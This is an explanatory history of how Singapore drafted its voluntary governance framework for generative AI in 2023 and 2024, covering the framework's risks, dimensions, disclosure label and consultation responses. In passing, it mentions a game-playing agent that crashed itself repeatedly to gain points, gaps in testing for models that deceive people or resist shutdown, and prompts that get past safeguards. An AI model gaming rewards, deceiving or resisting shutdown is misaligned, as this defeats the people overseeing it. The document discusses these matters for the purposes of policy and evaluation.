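# How Singapore Drafted Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, 2023 to 2024

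## The June 2023 discussion paper and what it built on

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI is a set of voluntary guidelines that Singapore issued for companies, governments and researchers who build, test or use AI systems that produce text, images and other content. Its recommendations fall under nine headings, called dimensions. Three documents make up its drafting history: a discussion paper of 7 June 2023, a draft released for public comment on 16 January 2024, and the final text of 30 May 2024.

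Three organisations wrote or published these texts. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's digital sector. The same statute gives it both jobs and, as Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde note in *Governing intelligence* (2025), lists promoting industry self-regulation, "where suitable", among its functions. Aicadium, an AI company founded by the state investor Temasek, sells computer-vision products to industry. The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary that IMDA launched in June 2023 to develop AI testing tools with industry. According to IMDA's launch release, which Microsoft reposted as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, seven "premier members" set the Foundation's direction: IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Some of the firms that the guidance concerns therefore help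 set the direction of one of its publishers. On its web page for the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), the Foundation calls the contents "practical suggestions".

The documents distinguish generative AI from "traditional AI", which predicts or classifies from past data. A traditional model that sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs learns the boundary between the two. A generative model learns the overall pattern of its training data and can then produce a new picture of a dog. Foundation models are generative models that developers train on very broad data so that other firms can adapt them to particular tasks. A firm can adapt one by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, or by writing an instruction, known as a prompt. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers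 and those judgements guide its later training.

### The 2019 and 2020 frameworks

By 2023 Singapore had been issuing AI guidance for four years. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator whose role the law assigns to IMDA, launched the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework at Davos on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020. The second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is based on two principles. Organisations that use AI to make decisions should keep the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric", with people's safety and well-being as the primary considerations.

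PDPC turned these principles into advice in four areas. One was internal governance, where it advised organisations to decide who is responsible for their AI systems, train those people and set up risk controls. For operations, another area, PDPC's one-page summary *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) advised them to check their data and models for bias and to choose measures such as explainability and regular tuning according to risk. A third was communication, where organisations were to tell customers and other stakeholders how they use AI.

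The remaining area, human involvement, has the most specific method. An organisation estimates how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then picks a level of oversight. A doctor who takes suggestions from an AI system but makes the diagnosis is "in the loop". A driver who lets a navigation system plan the route but can change it on the way is "over the loop". An online shop that recommends food products automatically can leave people "out of the loop", because a bad recommendation does little damage. PDPC added other factors, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human review is feasible, which it is not in high-speed trading.

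The advice suited a bank or a retailer that uses AI to make decisions about people, but it was less useful for a model that thousands of other firms build on. PDPC also left legal liability, intellectual property and effects on employment out of the framework, and generative AI soon made all three pressing. The minister's foreword of January 2020 did mention GPT-2, an early text generator. Allen and colleagues ask why a framework that PDPC presented as fit for any algorithm or technology needed a companion instead of an update, and they think this need somewhat undermines its claim to generality.

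### Release and authorship

IMDA and Aicadium released their joint discussion paper on 7 June 2023. The final framework gives only the month, but Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, said in a speech that day that they were releasing the paper "today" (*Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2023). IMDA's press release has the same date (IMDA, 2023).

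Sources differ slightly on who was responsible for the paper, *Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance*. IMDA and Aicadium say in its disclaimer that they produced it, and they alone hold the copyright. The final framework, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), lists the Foundation as a joint publisher in a footnote. Both statements can be true, because the Foundation could have helped publish the paper without helping to write it. The Foundation launched on the day the paper came out, which left it little chance to contribute to the text, and its download form still credits "Aicadium and IMDA". Most likely, those two wrote the paper and the Foundation helped to distribute it.

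### Why generative AI needed more policy

IMDA and Aicadium held that the existing principles still applied to generative AI, but gave two reasons for adding to them. First, other companies increasingly depend on a small number of generative models to build their products, so a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, and someone has to work out who is responsible for what along the chain. Second, the models produce realistic content at scale, which makes people easier to mislead, and they show growing abilities, such as reasoning, which raise the question of whether people will be able to control them.

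The paper sets out six risks, each with examples from the time.

| Risk | How it arises | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A model reproduces how people use language without a deep understanding of the world, so it can be wrong and still sound sure. | Language models made up stories of sexual harassment. |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Large models tend to memorise individual records from their training data and may repeat them. | Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. |
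| Disinformation, toxicity and cyber-threats | People can produce convincing false content in bulk, and those with little technical skill can produce malicious code. | Check Point Research used plain-English prompts to build a whole attack, from phishing email to malicious program. |
| Copyright | Developers collect protected works from the web for training, and models can imitate an artist's style. | Getty Images sued over the use of its watermarked photographs in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. |
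| Bias | Models take on the biases of the web and pass them to the applications that firms build on them. | The prompt "African worker" gave people in ragged clothes; "European worker" gave happy, affluent ones. |
| Value alignment | Developers find it hard to state a goal precisely, so a system may pursue a crude substitute for it. | A game-playing agent crashed itself over and over to gain points. |

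Some of the examples fit their risks better than others. Samsung's staff gave their code to a chatbot company, which is a different failure from a model repeating what it has memorised, although the first can lead to the second if the company trains on what users type. Not all six risks were new, despite the heading "New Risks With Generative AI", since bias was already a main concern of the 2020 framework. The final framework is more careful, listing bias and misuse among the old risks that generative AI has reinforced, and hallucination, copyright infringement and value alignment among the new ones.

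IMDA and Aicadium objected to the word "hallucination" for a model's mistakes. They preferred "confabulation" because, they argued, people should not attribute a mental state or an intent to deceive to a program that is filling in gaps.

IMDA and Aicadium discussed existential risk, the possibility that very powerful AI could threaten humanity's survival, in a separate box. They acknowledged that prominent experts had warned about this risk and had asked for an oversight agency, regulatory controls on the largest models and limits on access to computing power. They agreed that somebody should monitor very powerful AI, but restricted the paper to the trusted use of generative AI in the present because "real and present risks" also needed attention. They did not assess whether any of the experts' proposals was sound. Singapore has largely kept to this focus on the present. In *Where Is Singapore's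 AI Regulation Headed?*, a 2025 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Manoj Harjani observed that the country had "assiduously avoided" the debate over artificial superintelligence.

### The six dimensions

IMDA and Aicadium grouped their proposals under six dimensions and wanted policymakers to consider them together. The first was accountability. When an application goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the underlying model or in what another firm built on top of it. IMDA and Aicadium therefore proposed a shared responsibility framework, in which policymakers and developers settle in advance which party takes which precautions. The precedent was cloud computing, where Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services already specify which security measures they are responsible for and which their customers must handle.

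Such a division works only if the firm building the application knows what it is building on. IMDA and Aicadium therefore proposed standard disclosures about each model, on the analogy of the "nutrition labels" on food. A label would cover:

- the model's capabilities, limits and test results, including areas of uncertainty;
- the datasets behind it;
- the safeguards already in the model's design;
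- its intended and restricted uses.

"Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance" accepted that developers had legitimate trade secrets to protect and left open how to balance them against disclosure. Also under accountability, it proposed that the makers of generative tools, and the platforms that spread the output, invest in detecting and labelling AI-generated content.

On data use, IMDA and Aicadium mainly asked governments to tell companies how privacy and copyright law apply to AI training. Singapore's own Personal Data Protection Act, for example, lets organisations collect information from the public internet without consent if the collection is reasonable, but whether trawling the internet for training data is reasonable was still unsettled. IMDA and Aicadium wanted regulators to interpret such laws in a "facilitative" manner, with guardrails. They also wanted developers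 to disclose the type of data they train on, and suggested that organisations build trusted datasets together to reduce bias.

The dimension on model development and deployment is mainly about measurement. Each developer used its own benchmarks, so nobody could compare models properly. IMDA and Aicadium said policymakers should help develop common metrics for a model's safety, its performance at specific tasks, and its energy use and emissions. They called this a "no-regrets move", one worth making whatever happened later. The fourth dimension, assurance and evaluation, would add testers from outside the developer. No single body could write tests for every use of a general-purpose model, so they hoped to involve open-source programmers and to adopt the cybersecurity practice of paying outsiders a bounty for finding flaws. Outside testing might eventually grow into something like the monitoring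 of drug safety.

The proposal for safety and alignment research was that governments should invest in it so that the human capacity to control AI keeps pace with the systems, and that research centres should grow in Asia as well as in the US and EU. This research would take up the question of control that was set aside in the box on powerful AI. The sixth dimension, AI for the public good, covers public education and job training, guidance for smaller companies, and shared infrastructure on which they could develop and test models.

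None of these proposals depends on a statute. In the launch release, IMDA said the specific ideas were meant to help countries' rules work together whether governments adopted them "as hard or soft laws". Separately, IMDA and Aicadium took a position on whether Singapore itself should legislate.

### The case for waiting, and its critics

The June 2023 paper described international discussion as moving towards direct government control over model development, for instance through limits on access to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It doubted that such rules would work yet, though it did not deny that legislatures could pass them.

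They argue first that a regulator can enforce a safety rule only if its staff can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which takes expertise, tests and standards. In 2023 the tests were mostly still research projects. Methods for testing traditional AI did not carry over to generative AI, because they score a model against known correct answers and much generated content has none. People outside IMDA saw the same gap. In the AI Verify Foundation's account of the launch conference, *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023*, Michael Sellitto of the AI developer Anthropic stresses the lack of good ways to evaluate models. Five months later the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, acknowledged that his government, like most, knew no more about AI than the industry did, as Goh reported in *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience* (2023).

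Countries already have data protection acts and sector-specific rules that may cover many of the harms, and governments can update these laws where they fall short. IMDA and Aicadium also warned that overly restrictive regulation of open-source models could stifle innovation by hindering collaboration and access. They concluded that governments should consider regulation carefully and invest in tools and standards in the meantime.

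This is an argument about timing. In the launch release, IMDA said that Singapore did "not currently intend" to introduce general AI regulation and that the technical work would prepare the ground for effective regulation later. A month later, the ministry gave Parliament a similar answer in *MCI Response to PQ on Feasibility of Establishing Body* (2023), saying that it would not adopt one-size-fits-all regulation but was ready to adjust. The argument lacks a test for when the waiting should end. The step about existing laws is also narrower than it looks, because IMDA and Aicadium applied it mainly to the deployment and downstream use of AI, while their first reason for new policy was that faults begin further up, in the base models.

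Critics have questioned the lack of compulsion. Teng's *Navigating the perilous road of Generative AI* (2023) reports that at the same summit, Kay Firth-Butterfield of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology asked of models that give plainly wrong answers without liability, "what is the incentive to actually make those answers better?" Allen and colleagues grant that voluntary compliance has allowed AI to develop quickly in Singapore, but think the absence of strict mechanisms leaves long-term accountability in doubt and suggest a more enforceable structure. Harjani doubts that existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough, and considers deliberate misuse and attacks on AI systems neglected dangers. In a response to Harjani, *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, the director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law went further, arguing that soft regulation "is not neutrality"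 because it is a decision to let market actors build the infrastructure, and suggesting that the rules be hardened sector by sector.

In *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the public-service journal *ETHOS*, the government replies that laws that come too early may prove ineffective and that Singapore is "not defenceless" without them. Officials can already order corrections to false news, whether or not a machine wrote it. Fair-employment guidelines hold employers accountable for bias at work even when an AI model caused it, and the offence of "sextortion" applies whether or not the offender used AI. Allen and colleagues add, in the government's favour, that Singapore can legislate faster than most countries if something goes wrong. They also note that injured people can sue in contract or tort, although Singapore has no product liability law.

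The reply is persuasive about harms that have an identifiable culprit inside Singapore, but less so about the problem of the base model. *ETHOS* concedes that dealing with the harmful effects of AI is one thing and preventing them through design is "quite another", and the disclosure and testing proposals were meant for prevention. The critics have the stronger argument on those proposals, because a developer that prefers not to disclose loses nothing under voluntary guidance except, perhaps, some trust. Teo's comparison in the launch speech also supports the critics. She likened AI safeguards to brakes, speed limits and seatbelts, which give road users confidence, but speed limits are compulsory.

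Singapore still had no general AI law in September 2026, when Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026) described its reliance on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. But the minister, Teo, had changed her tone. That month she said AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). In October she called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient because malicious users can get around them by turning to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). IMDA and Aicadium had warned against regulating those models too strictly. Days after Teo's October remarks, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was looking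 at firmer measures.

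## How the January 2024 draft turned six dimensions into nine

In June 2023 IMDA and Aicadium had given immature testing as a reason not to regulate yet, and much of the work that followed was about testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), a discussion draft from October that year, surveys the available tests for large language models (LLMs), which generate text. The Foundation sorted these tests into five groups: general abilities such as reasoning, performance in fields such as medicine, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses. It also recommended a minimum set of tests before release, whatever the model's purpose, covering bias, factual accuracy, toxic output, robustness against unexpected input, and leaks of training data.

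The Foundation found large gaps in the available tests. It found none for whether a model can deceive people, can plan over long periods, or would resist a shutdown. Most datasets were in English, and definitions of toxicity were largely Western. To check whether a model repeats its training data, a tester also has to know what the data were, which developers rarely reveal. The Foundation therefore assumed that LLMs had probably trained on a well-known collection of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. It warned that it was not vouching for the reliability of the tests it recommended.

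IMDA introduced the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox in the same month so that companies could try out testing together. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2023), each case was meant to include, where possible, a model developer, an application deployer and a third-party tester, with regulators such as PDPC taking part. The January draft gives responsibilities to the same three parties.

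Singapore also worked on compatibility with American guidance. Its digital ministry announced on 13 October, in MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), that IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had completed a "crosswalk", a table that matches items in one framework with items in the other. This should lower compliance costs for companies that follow both. In the table NIST (2023) published, the American requirement to have working risk-management policies corresponds to checks under eight Singaporean principles, from transparency to human oversight. The checks come from AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, and not from the Model AI Governance Framework. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, AI Verify supported only models that learn from labelled examples,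 not generative ones. The crosswalk therefore gave the January draft a precedent for international alignment but little content.

The last input was the national AI strategy of 4 December 2023. Its priorities include infrastructure, talent and trusted governance, according to AGORA's policy archive entry, *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023). The strategy did not change Singapore's approach to regulation. In slides for an international standards committee that month, Singapore still planned "for now" to support voluntary adoption by industry (JTC 1, 2023).

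### The launch in Davos

Josephine Teo presented the draft on 16 January 2024 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Explaining the venue in The Star's *Singapore seeks international feedback on new governance framework for generative AI* (2024), Teo said that no country can govern AI alone and that in such a young field "somebody has to offer something, put it on the table". Singapore had worked on the draft in parallel with the national strategy. Teo expected each sector to develop its own version, as finance and healthcare had done with the 2019 framework. She also said that Singapore and the US were taking their alignment work to international standards bodies. IMDA invited comments until 15 March and planned to finish the text in mid-2024.

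### Where the subjects moved

IMDA and the Foundation kept all six of the earlier dimensions, some under slightly different names, and added three: incident reporting, security and content provenance. The table compares the draft's nine dimensions with the six in the June 2023 discussion paper. The draft is available as AGORA's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024).

| January 2024 dimension | Place in June 2023 | Main change |
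|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Accountability | Adds compensation after harm; disclosure and content labelling move elsewhere |
| Data | Data use | Adds technologies that protect privacy during training |
| Trusted development and deployment | Model development and deployment | Takes over model disclosure from accountability |
| Incident reporting | A mention of vulnerability reporting under assurance and evaluation | Becomes a dimension and now covers harm that has already happened |
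| Testing and assurance | Assurance and evaluation | Adds accreditation of testers |
| Security | Remarks on adversarial testing and attacks under assurance and safety research | Becomes a dimension |
| Content provenance | Content labelling under accountability | Becomes a dimension |
| Safety and alignment R&D | Safety and alignment research | Adds a map of research directions and cooperation between national institutes |
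| AI for public good | Generative AI for public good | Adds public services and sustainability |

IMDA and the Foundation credited discussions with other governments, international organisations, researchers and AI companies, but did not connect any particular change to them.

The list of core principles at the end changed too. IMDA and Aicadium had named accountability, transparency, fairness, explainability and robustness. The January list has security in place of explainability, the principle that people should be able to find out why a system produced a particular result. This is odd, because the draft's executive summary lists lack of explainability among the old risks that generative AI has reinforced.

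IMDA and the Foundation gave no reason for the substitution, and some early readers missed it. Fox Rothschild's *AIVF, IMDA propose model governance framework for generative AI* (2024) still said the draft rested on the principle that AI decisions should be "explainable, transparent and fair", and OpenGov Asia also named explainability as a core principle. Both may have relied on launch material that repeated the 2020 framework's wording.

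*Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* comes closest to explaining these changes. The AI Verify Foundation left explainability out of its minimum tests because most LLMs are "black boxes" whose outputs are hard to explain, and said it might reconsider if research made them easier to interpret. But it also left out security, on the ground that security mainly concerns how an organisation protects its systems. Its reasoning could therefore explain why explainability was dropped, but not why security was added. Security was probably added because it has its own dimension. Explainability remains in the draft as a research topic. Under safety research, IMDA and the Foundation mention mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal networks to find the source of problematic behaviour.

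### Responsibility before and after harm

On accountability, the draft keeps the June idea of shared responsibility and assigns each firm in the supply chain duties according to how much it controls. The chain typically includes a model developer, an application deployer and a cloud company that hosts the application. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on a closed model, which it can use only through the developer's service, it cannot inspect or retrain the model. The developer would therefore be responsible for making the model safe, and the insurer for its own instructions, documents and filters. With an open model, the insurer could change the model and would be responsible for more. IMDA and the Foundation wanted deployers of open models to download them from reputable platforms, in case someone had tampered with the files.

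Cloud companies had already extended their division of duties to AI, mainly for security, and the draft proposed applying the same approach to other safety concerns. IMDA and the Foundation thought model developers should lead this work because they know their models best. In June 2023, IMDA and Aicadium had wanted policymakers to create the division together with developers, so the draft gave industry more of the lead. This uses developers' knowledge, but it also lets them draft the terms when they are often the strongest party in the chain.

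Some harms will not be covered by any division of responsibility that firms agree in advance, and the draft sets out several forms of compensation for these. A developer can give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain claims arising from its product. Some developers had begun to do this for third-party copyright claims. A copyright indemnity protects a customer sued by an artist but does not help a patient misled by a chatbot.

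For less clear-cut harms, IMDA and the Foundation suggested that governments update their liability laws. They cited two proposed EU directives meant to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product had caused them damage. For harms that updated laws still didn't cover, they raised the possibility of no-fault insurance, which pays an injured person without anyone having to prove who was at fault.

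### Reporting flaws and incidents

IMDA and the Foundation modelled incident reporting on cybersecurity, where reporting starts before anything has gone wrong. When an independent researcher reports a software flaw, the company typically has 90 days to fix it, publish it and credit the researcher. Publishing the flaw also lets users protect themselves. AI developers would open similar channels for reporting safety flaws, which might include a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards.

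The comparison with software is imperfect because a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and check the repair, while a generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time. IMDA and the Foundation acknowledged in the security section that this unpredictability makes the usual evaluation methods harder to apply, but they did not explain how a developer would show that it had fixed a flaw.

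Organisations would need an internal process for reporting and remedying incidents. Depending on the severity of the effects and the extent of AI's involvement, they might also notify the public and the government. The draft envisages an equivalent of the Information Sharing and Analysis Centres, trusted bodies through which organisations share information about cyber threats. Organisations would also report to the authorities where the law requires it. IMDA and the Foundation wanted this reporting to be proportionate, meaning reasonably complete but still practical.

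### When governments would see more

Most of the disclosure in the draft is meant for other companies and the public. Governments would get more information about potentially high-risk models, such as advanced models with implications for national security or society. Policymakers would define risk thresholds, and models above them would face additional oversight. In June 2023, IMDA and Aicadium had doubted that governments were ready to control model development. The thresholds are a small step toward such control.

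IMDA and the Foundation also raised the possibility of a baseline set of "required" safety tests, which the industry would define in consultation with policymakers. Individual sectors could add to it, for instance by mandating high accuracy in medical diagnosis. "Required" is a strong word for voluntary guidance, and it supports the reading in Data Protection Report's legal commentary *Singapore proposes governance framework for generative ai* (2024) that the draft shows where policymakers may intervene in future.

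### The other dimensions

On data, IMDA and the Foundation again asked regulators to explain how privacy law applies to AI training. They were more cautious on copyright, asking policymakers to encourage dialogue and look for solutions "in line with market realities", whereas the June paper had suggested guidelines under which developers might, for example, disclose their use of copyrighted material. The draft also suggested that governments could work with local communities to collect representative training data, for instance in languages with little digital text.

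Testing and assurance would eventually rely on common standards and accredited, independent testers. At first, though, outside testers would use the same benchmarks as developers, so they could check a developer's results but would miss any problems the benchmarks miss. The security proposals include filters that block unsafe prompts and forensic tools that look for malicious code hidden in a model.

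Content provenance depends on digital watermarks, which mark content as AI-made, and cryptographic provenance, which attaches a verifiable record of where the content came from. IMDA and the Foundation acknowledged that people can strip this information out, that few consumers understand it, and that malicious users could exploit the tools to make false content look authentic. They therefore wanted publishers to help display the information and the industry to standardise which kinds of edit to label, since an image with one altered corner is different from one that AI made entirely.

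For safety research, the draft proposed systematically mapping research directions and cooperation between the new AI safety institutes in the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore. One priority was early testing for dangerous abilities such as long-term planning, for which the October catalogue had found no existing test. The dimension on AI for public good covered access for the public and small firms, better public services, retraining for workers, and energy-efficient computing.

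### From four disclosures to seven

The label that developers would attach to their models is the clearest example of how the proposals grew. IMDA and Aicadium had compared it to a food nutrition label. The January draft called it a "food label" and expanded it from four items to seven.

| June 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, limits and test results, including areas of uncertainty | Evaluation results |
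| (part of the item above) | Risks and limitations, with steps to address them |
| Training datasets | Types of training data and how the developer processed them |
| Safeguards in the model's design | Mitigations and safety measures |
| Intended and restricted use | Intended use |
| None | Training infrastructure, with estimated environmental impact where possible |
| None | How the developer uses and protects users' data |

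The count of seven items slightly overstates the growth, because one of the three additions comes from splitting an old item. The items' usefulness depends on what a deployer needs to know. For example, a group of clinics might be choosing between two models for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Both models score well on a medical test in English. The clinics might learn from the separate entry for risks and limitations that one model makes more mistakes in Malay and Tamil, which the English test would not show.

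The clinics would learn from the entry on users' data whether the developer keeps patients' messages or trains on them. Samsung's employees had this problem with ChatGPT, which at the time used prompts for further training unless users opted out. A clinic could reasonably reject a model for this alone. The entry on training infrastructure would help the clinics compare the environmental impact of the two models, but it would be little help in judging whether either gives safe advice on medicines.

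The new label also lacks the June version's entry for restricted uses, where the clinics might have learnt that a developer did not allow its model to give medical advice. The January version mentions only intended use, so the clinics would have to infer any such restriction from what the developer leaves out.

IMDA and the Foundation let developers weigh openness against protecting proprietary information when filling in the label. They also warned that bad actors might use the details to game the system, a reason for withholding them that the June paper had not given for its label. Two developers could therefore complete all seven entries and still disclose very different amounts. To address this, the draft proposes a common baseline, which the industry would agree on by itself or with help from governments and third parties. The baseline would also apply to application deployers, so the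 clinics would have to make their own disclosures.

### What the draft left undecided

Teo told The Straits Times, in a report republished by The Star, that AI governance was still largely a matter of setting principles, because companies and the government were still trying out generative AI and it was hard to tell which uses would spread. This is a fair reason for leaving out detailed rules for each use, but a less convincing one for leaving out the risk thresholds, which concern the model itself. IMDA and the Foundation left these thresholds to "policymakers". The draft did not specify whether each country would set its own or what they would measure, such as a model's abilities, computing power or number of users, so a developer could not tell whether its model would meet them.

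The January 2024 draft called a definition of "severe AI incidents" key to formal reporting but did not supply one. Without a definition, two companies with the same failure could reasonably disagree about whether to report it. Each country would adjust the reporting requirements to its own circumstances, using the EU's forthcoming AI Act as a reference point.

The draft also does not specify who would pay for no-fault insurance. It could be developers, deployers, users or taxpayers, and the choice matters because a developer that does not contribute has less reason to prevent harm. Payment for training data was also unsettled. See Jinli Jean, a nominated member of Parliament, asked whether the ministry would consider a licensing model that compensates rights holders fairly. In its written answer of February 2024, *MCI's response to PQ on AI Governance* (MDDI, 2024), the ministry welcomed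 input from all stakeholders and noted that See had deferred a related question, but it did not address licensing.

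## Who responded to the public consultation and what they asked for

Anyone could comment on these open points, or on the rest of the draft, until 15 March 2024. According to Asia IP's *Public consultation on draft Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), IMDA invited comments by email from Singapore and abroad.

IMDA does not appear to have published the comments or a summary of them. The AI Verify Foundation says on its web page that the feedback was "instructive" in finalising the framework, but does not say what respondents asked for. The remaining evidence is the acknowledgements in the final framework and the submissions that respondents put online themselves.

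At least four organisations responded to the consultation. Three are technology trade groups: BSA, which represents makers of business software (*Comments on Public Consultation on Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI*, 2024); the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), which represents a wide range of technology and communications firms; and ACT | The App Association, which represents small software developers (*Comments of ACT*, 2024). The fourth, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, wrote *Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (ACCA, 2024) mainly from the viewpoint of those who use or check AI systems. The technology industry's requests are therefore much better documented than anyone else's.

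### The 85 names in the acknowledgements

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation thanked 85 people and organisations for feedback: 37 under industry, 29 under government, research institutions and associations, and 19 individuals. These headings are loose, with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, listed under industry and the individuals listed without affiliations, so the table groups some of the names by interest.

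| Interest | Names on the list include |
|---|---|
| Companies that build AI models | Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Companies that mainly use AI | Mastercard, Singapore Airlines, Telenor, Visa |
| Auditors and testers | ACCA, Ernst & Young, KPMG, Resaro |
| Technology trade groups | Asia Internet Coalition, BSA, CCIA, The App Association |
| Copyright owners | International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), Motion Picture Association (MPA), Recording Industry Association Singapore, Copyright Licensing and Administration Society |
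| Governments | Singapore's Ministry of Health, the US Department of Commerce |
| Privacy and AI policy groups | Centre for AI and Digital Policy, Future of Privacy Forum |
| AI safety researchers | Apollo Research, Shaun Ee, Oliver Guest |

The list contains fewer independent views than names. Nine of the 37 industry names, including Adobe, Cisco and SAP, are members of BSA and so could comment both directly and through their trade group. BSA belongs to the AI Verify Foundation. The list also includes Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, four of the premier members that set the Foundation's direction. It includes no recognisable trade union or consumer association, although a few names, such as "HM" and "Vibrations", are hard to identify.

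The list identifies who commented, but not what they said or whether they liked the draft. The US Department of Commerce, for example, may have written about compatibility with American guidance, since its agency NIST had just completed its crosswalk with IMDA, but that is a guess. Searches found no published submission from the Asia Internet Coalition, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, IFPI, the MPA, Apollo Research, Guest or Ee. Submissions from the safety researchers would have been especially useful, because these researchers had the most reason to press IMDA on the risk thresholds that the draft left undefined.

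### How much developers should answer for

BSA accepted the draft's proposal that model developers lead the work on dividing responsibility, but did not want them to carry most of the duties. It argued that a developer knows how it trained a model but not enough about how other companies deploy it. If a company screens job applicants with a system that the developer did not design for high-risk uses, BSA would make that company responsible for managing the risk.

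BSA is right that a developer cannot foresee every use, but the company that screens applicants cannot look inside a closed model and depends on the developer to tell it about any bias. BSA supported sharing relevant information along the supply chain but opposed any requirement to disclose confidential commercial information. The case for making the customer answer for the result weakens as the developer withholds more on that ground.

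CCIA wanted to extend responsibility to end-users who misuse a well-designed system. It preferred that developers correct problems as they arise, and opposed general rights to redress, which it feared would be a vague and constant threat to developers. It also called indemnities and insurance premature, arguing that industry roles were still unsettled and that nobody had studied the risks, or the gaps in what each party knows, well enough to allocate them.

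This is a reasonable argument against fixing detailed insurance terms in early 2024, but it is weaker against no-fault insurance, which could pay out even while the roles remain unsettled. Some developers were already offering indemnities for copyright claims, so they did not consider that form of protection premature.

CCIA also objected to the draft's definition of "open source", which covered only models whose developers release everything needed to retrain them from scratch, including the training data. It said that a developer may have permission to use data but not to share it, and asked IMDA to treat openness as a spectrum. It also suggested a broader EU definition that would remove the need to separate "open source" from "open weights", where a developer releases the trained model but not the data or training code. Treating openness as a spectrum makes sense, but merging the two categories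 would work against it. A deployer that has only the weights can alter a model but cannot check what went into it, which affects what the deployer can fairly be held responsible for.

CCIA also objected to the advice that deployers download open models from "reputable platforms". It argued that countries disagree about who is reputable, and that IMDA could end up judging between rival states' technology or in effect running a certification scheme. But the draft's advice was about download sites and the risk of tampered files, while CCIA treated it largely as a judgement on the developers, which is a much more political matter.

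### Who should test, and what

The published submissions disagree about third-party testing. BSA asked IMDA not to require third-party tests or suggest that companies should always commission them. It argued that the technical standards for AI testing were still immature and that outside testers would need access to trade secrets. BSA preferred internal testing by employees independent of the team that built the system, which it thought would likely be the more powerful tool.

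ACCA supported third-party assurance and considered the tester's independence critical. It thought the public would benefit if regulation, or failing that the market, required a consistent global framework for this work. ACCA was studying how to apply ISAE 3000 to AI. Accountants already have this international standard for assurance other than audits and reviews of past financial information, and people outside the profession can use it too. ACCA also wanted the framework to recognise that an assurance provider will sometimes need specialists, for instance to judge whether someone could have poisoned a complex model's training data.

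Each group's position suits its members, since BSA's would undergo the tests and ACCA's could earn fees from them. BSA was partly arguing against something IMDA had not proposed, because the framework is voluntary, but the draft's mention of "required" safety tests gave it some reason to worry. BSA's point about trade secrets is fair, but auditors routinely handle confidential accounts. Even a separate internal team still works for the company that wants to sell the model. ACCA has the better argument where a failure would hurt people outside the company.

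IMDA and the Foundation had discussed how to test and who should do it, and ACCA's most useful suggestion was to add "what to test". An application may use another company's foundation model, draw data from several outside sources, run on a third company's cloud and pass some decisions to human staff. If an auditor checks only the application but its customers assume the audit also covered the foundation model, they will trust the result more than they should. ACCA wanted assurance work to establish which of these parts it covers.

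CCIA also asked what developers should test for, but it wanted a list of harms. It urged IMDA to consult companies and other agencies and then specify which risks and types of content matter, arguing that open-ended searches for loosely defined harms rarely succeed. It added that most technology firms lack experts in biology or chemistry, while governments are likely to have them. The request is in tension with CCIA's general call for flexibility, but it is practical and would give outside testers specific risks to check for.

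CCIA also asked IMDA to define testing more broadly than red teaming, in which people attack a model to make it misbehave. Because red teaming takes a lot of staff time and money, CCIA wanted any obligation to apply only to the most powerful models, as in the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The draft was broader than this request implies, since ACCA, in its comments on the draft, endorsed both red teaming and benchmarking, which scores a model on standard questions.

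### Labels on AI-made content

The trade groups supported content provenance but wanted different things from it. BSA asked IMDA to back C2PA, an open standard for cryptographic provenance. Adobe and Microsoft, both BSA members, are among the companies that lead the standard's development.

CCIA wanted to limit labels to audio, images and video that people could mistake for the real thing, with none on text. Many people rewrite AI drafts, so a permanent watermark could suggest that a machine wrote the whole piece. Text watermarks are also easy to remove. These were good reasons not to label text, at least with the technology of the time.

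Jose Miguelito Enriquez of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies argued in a public commentary for the school, *Singapore's Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance* (2024), that labels would work only if everyone agreed on a single tamperproof standard. Enriquez mentioned a recent online deepfake video of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

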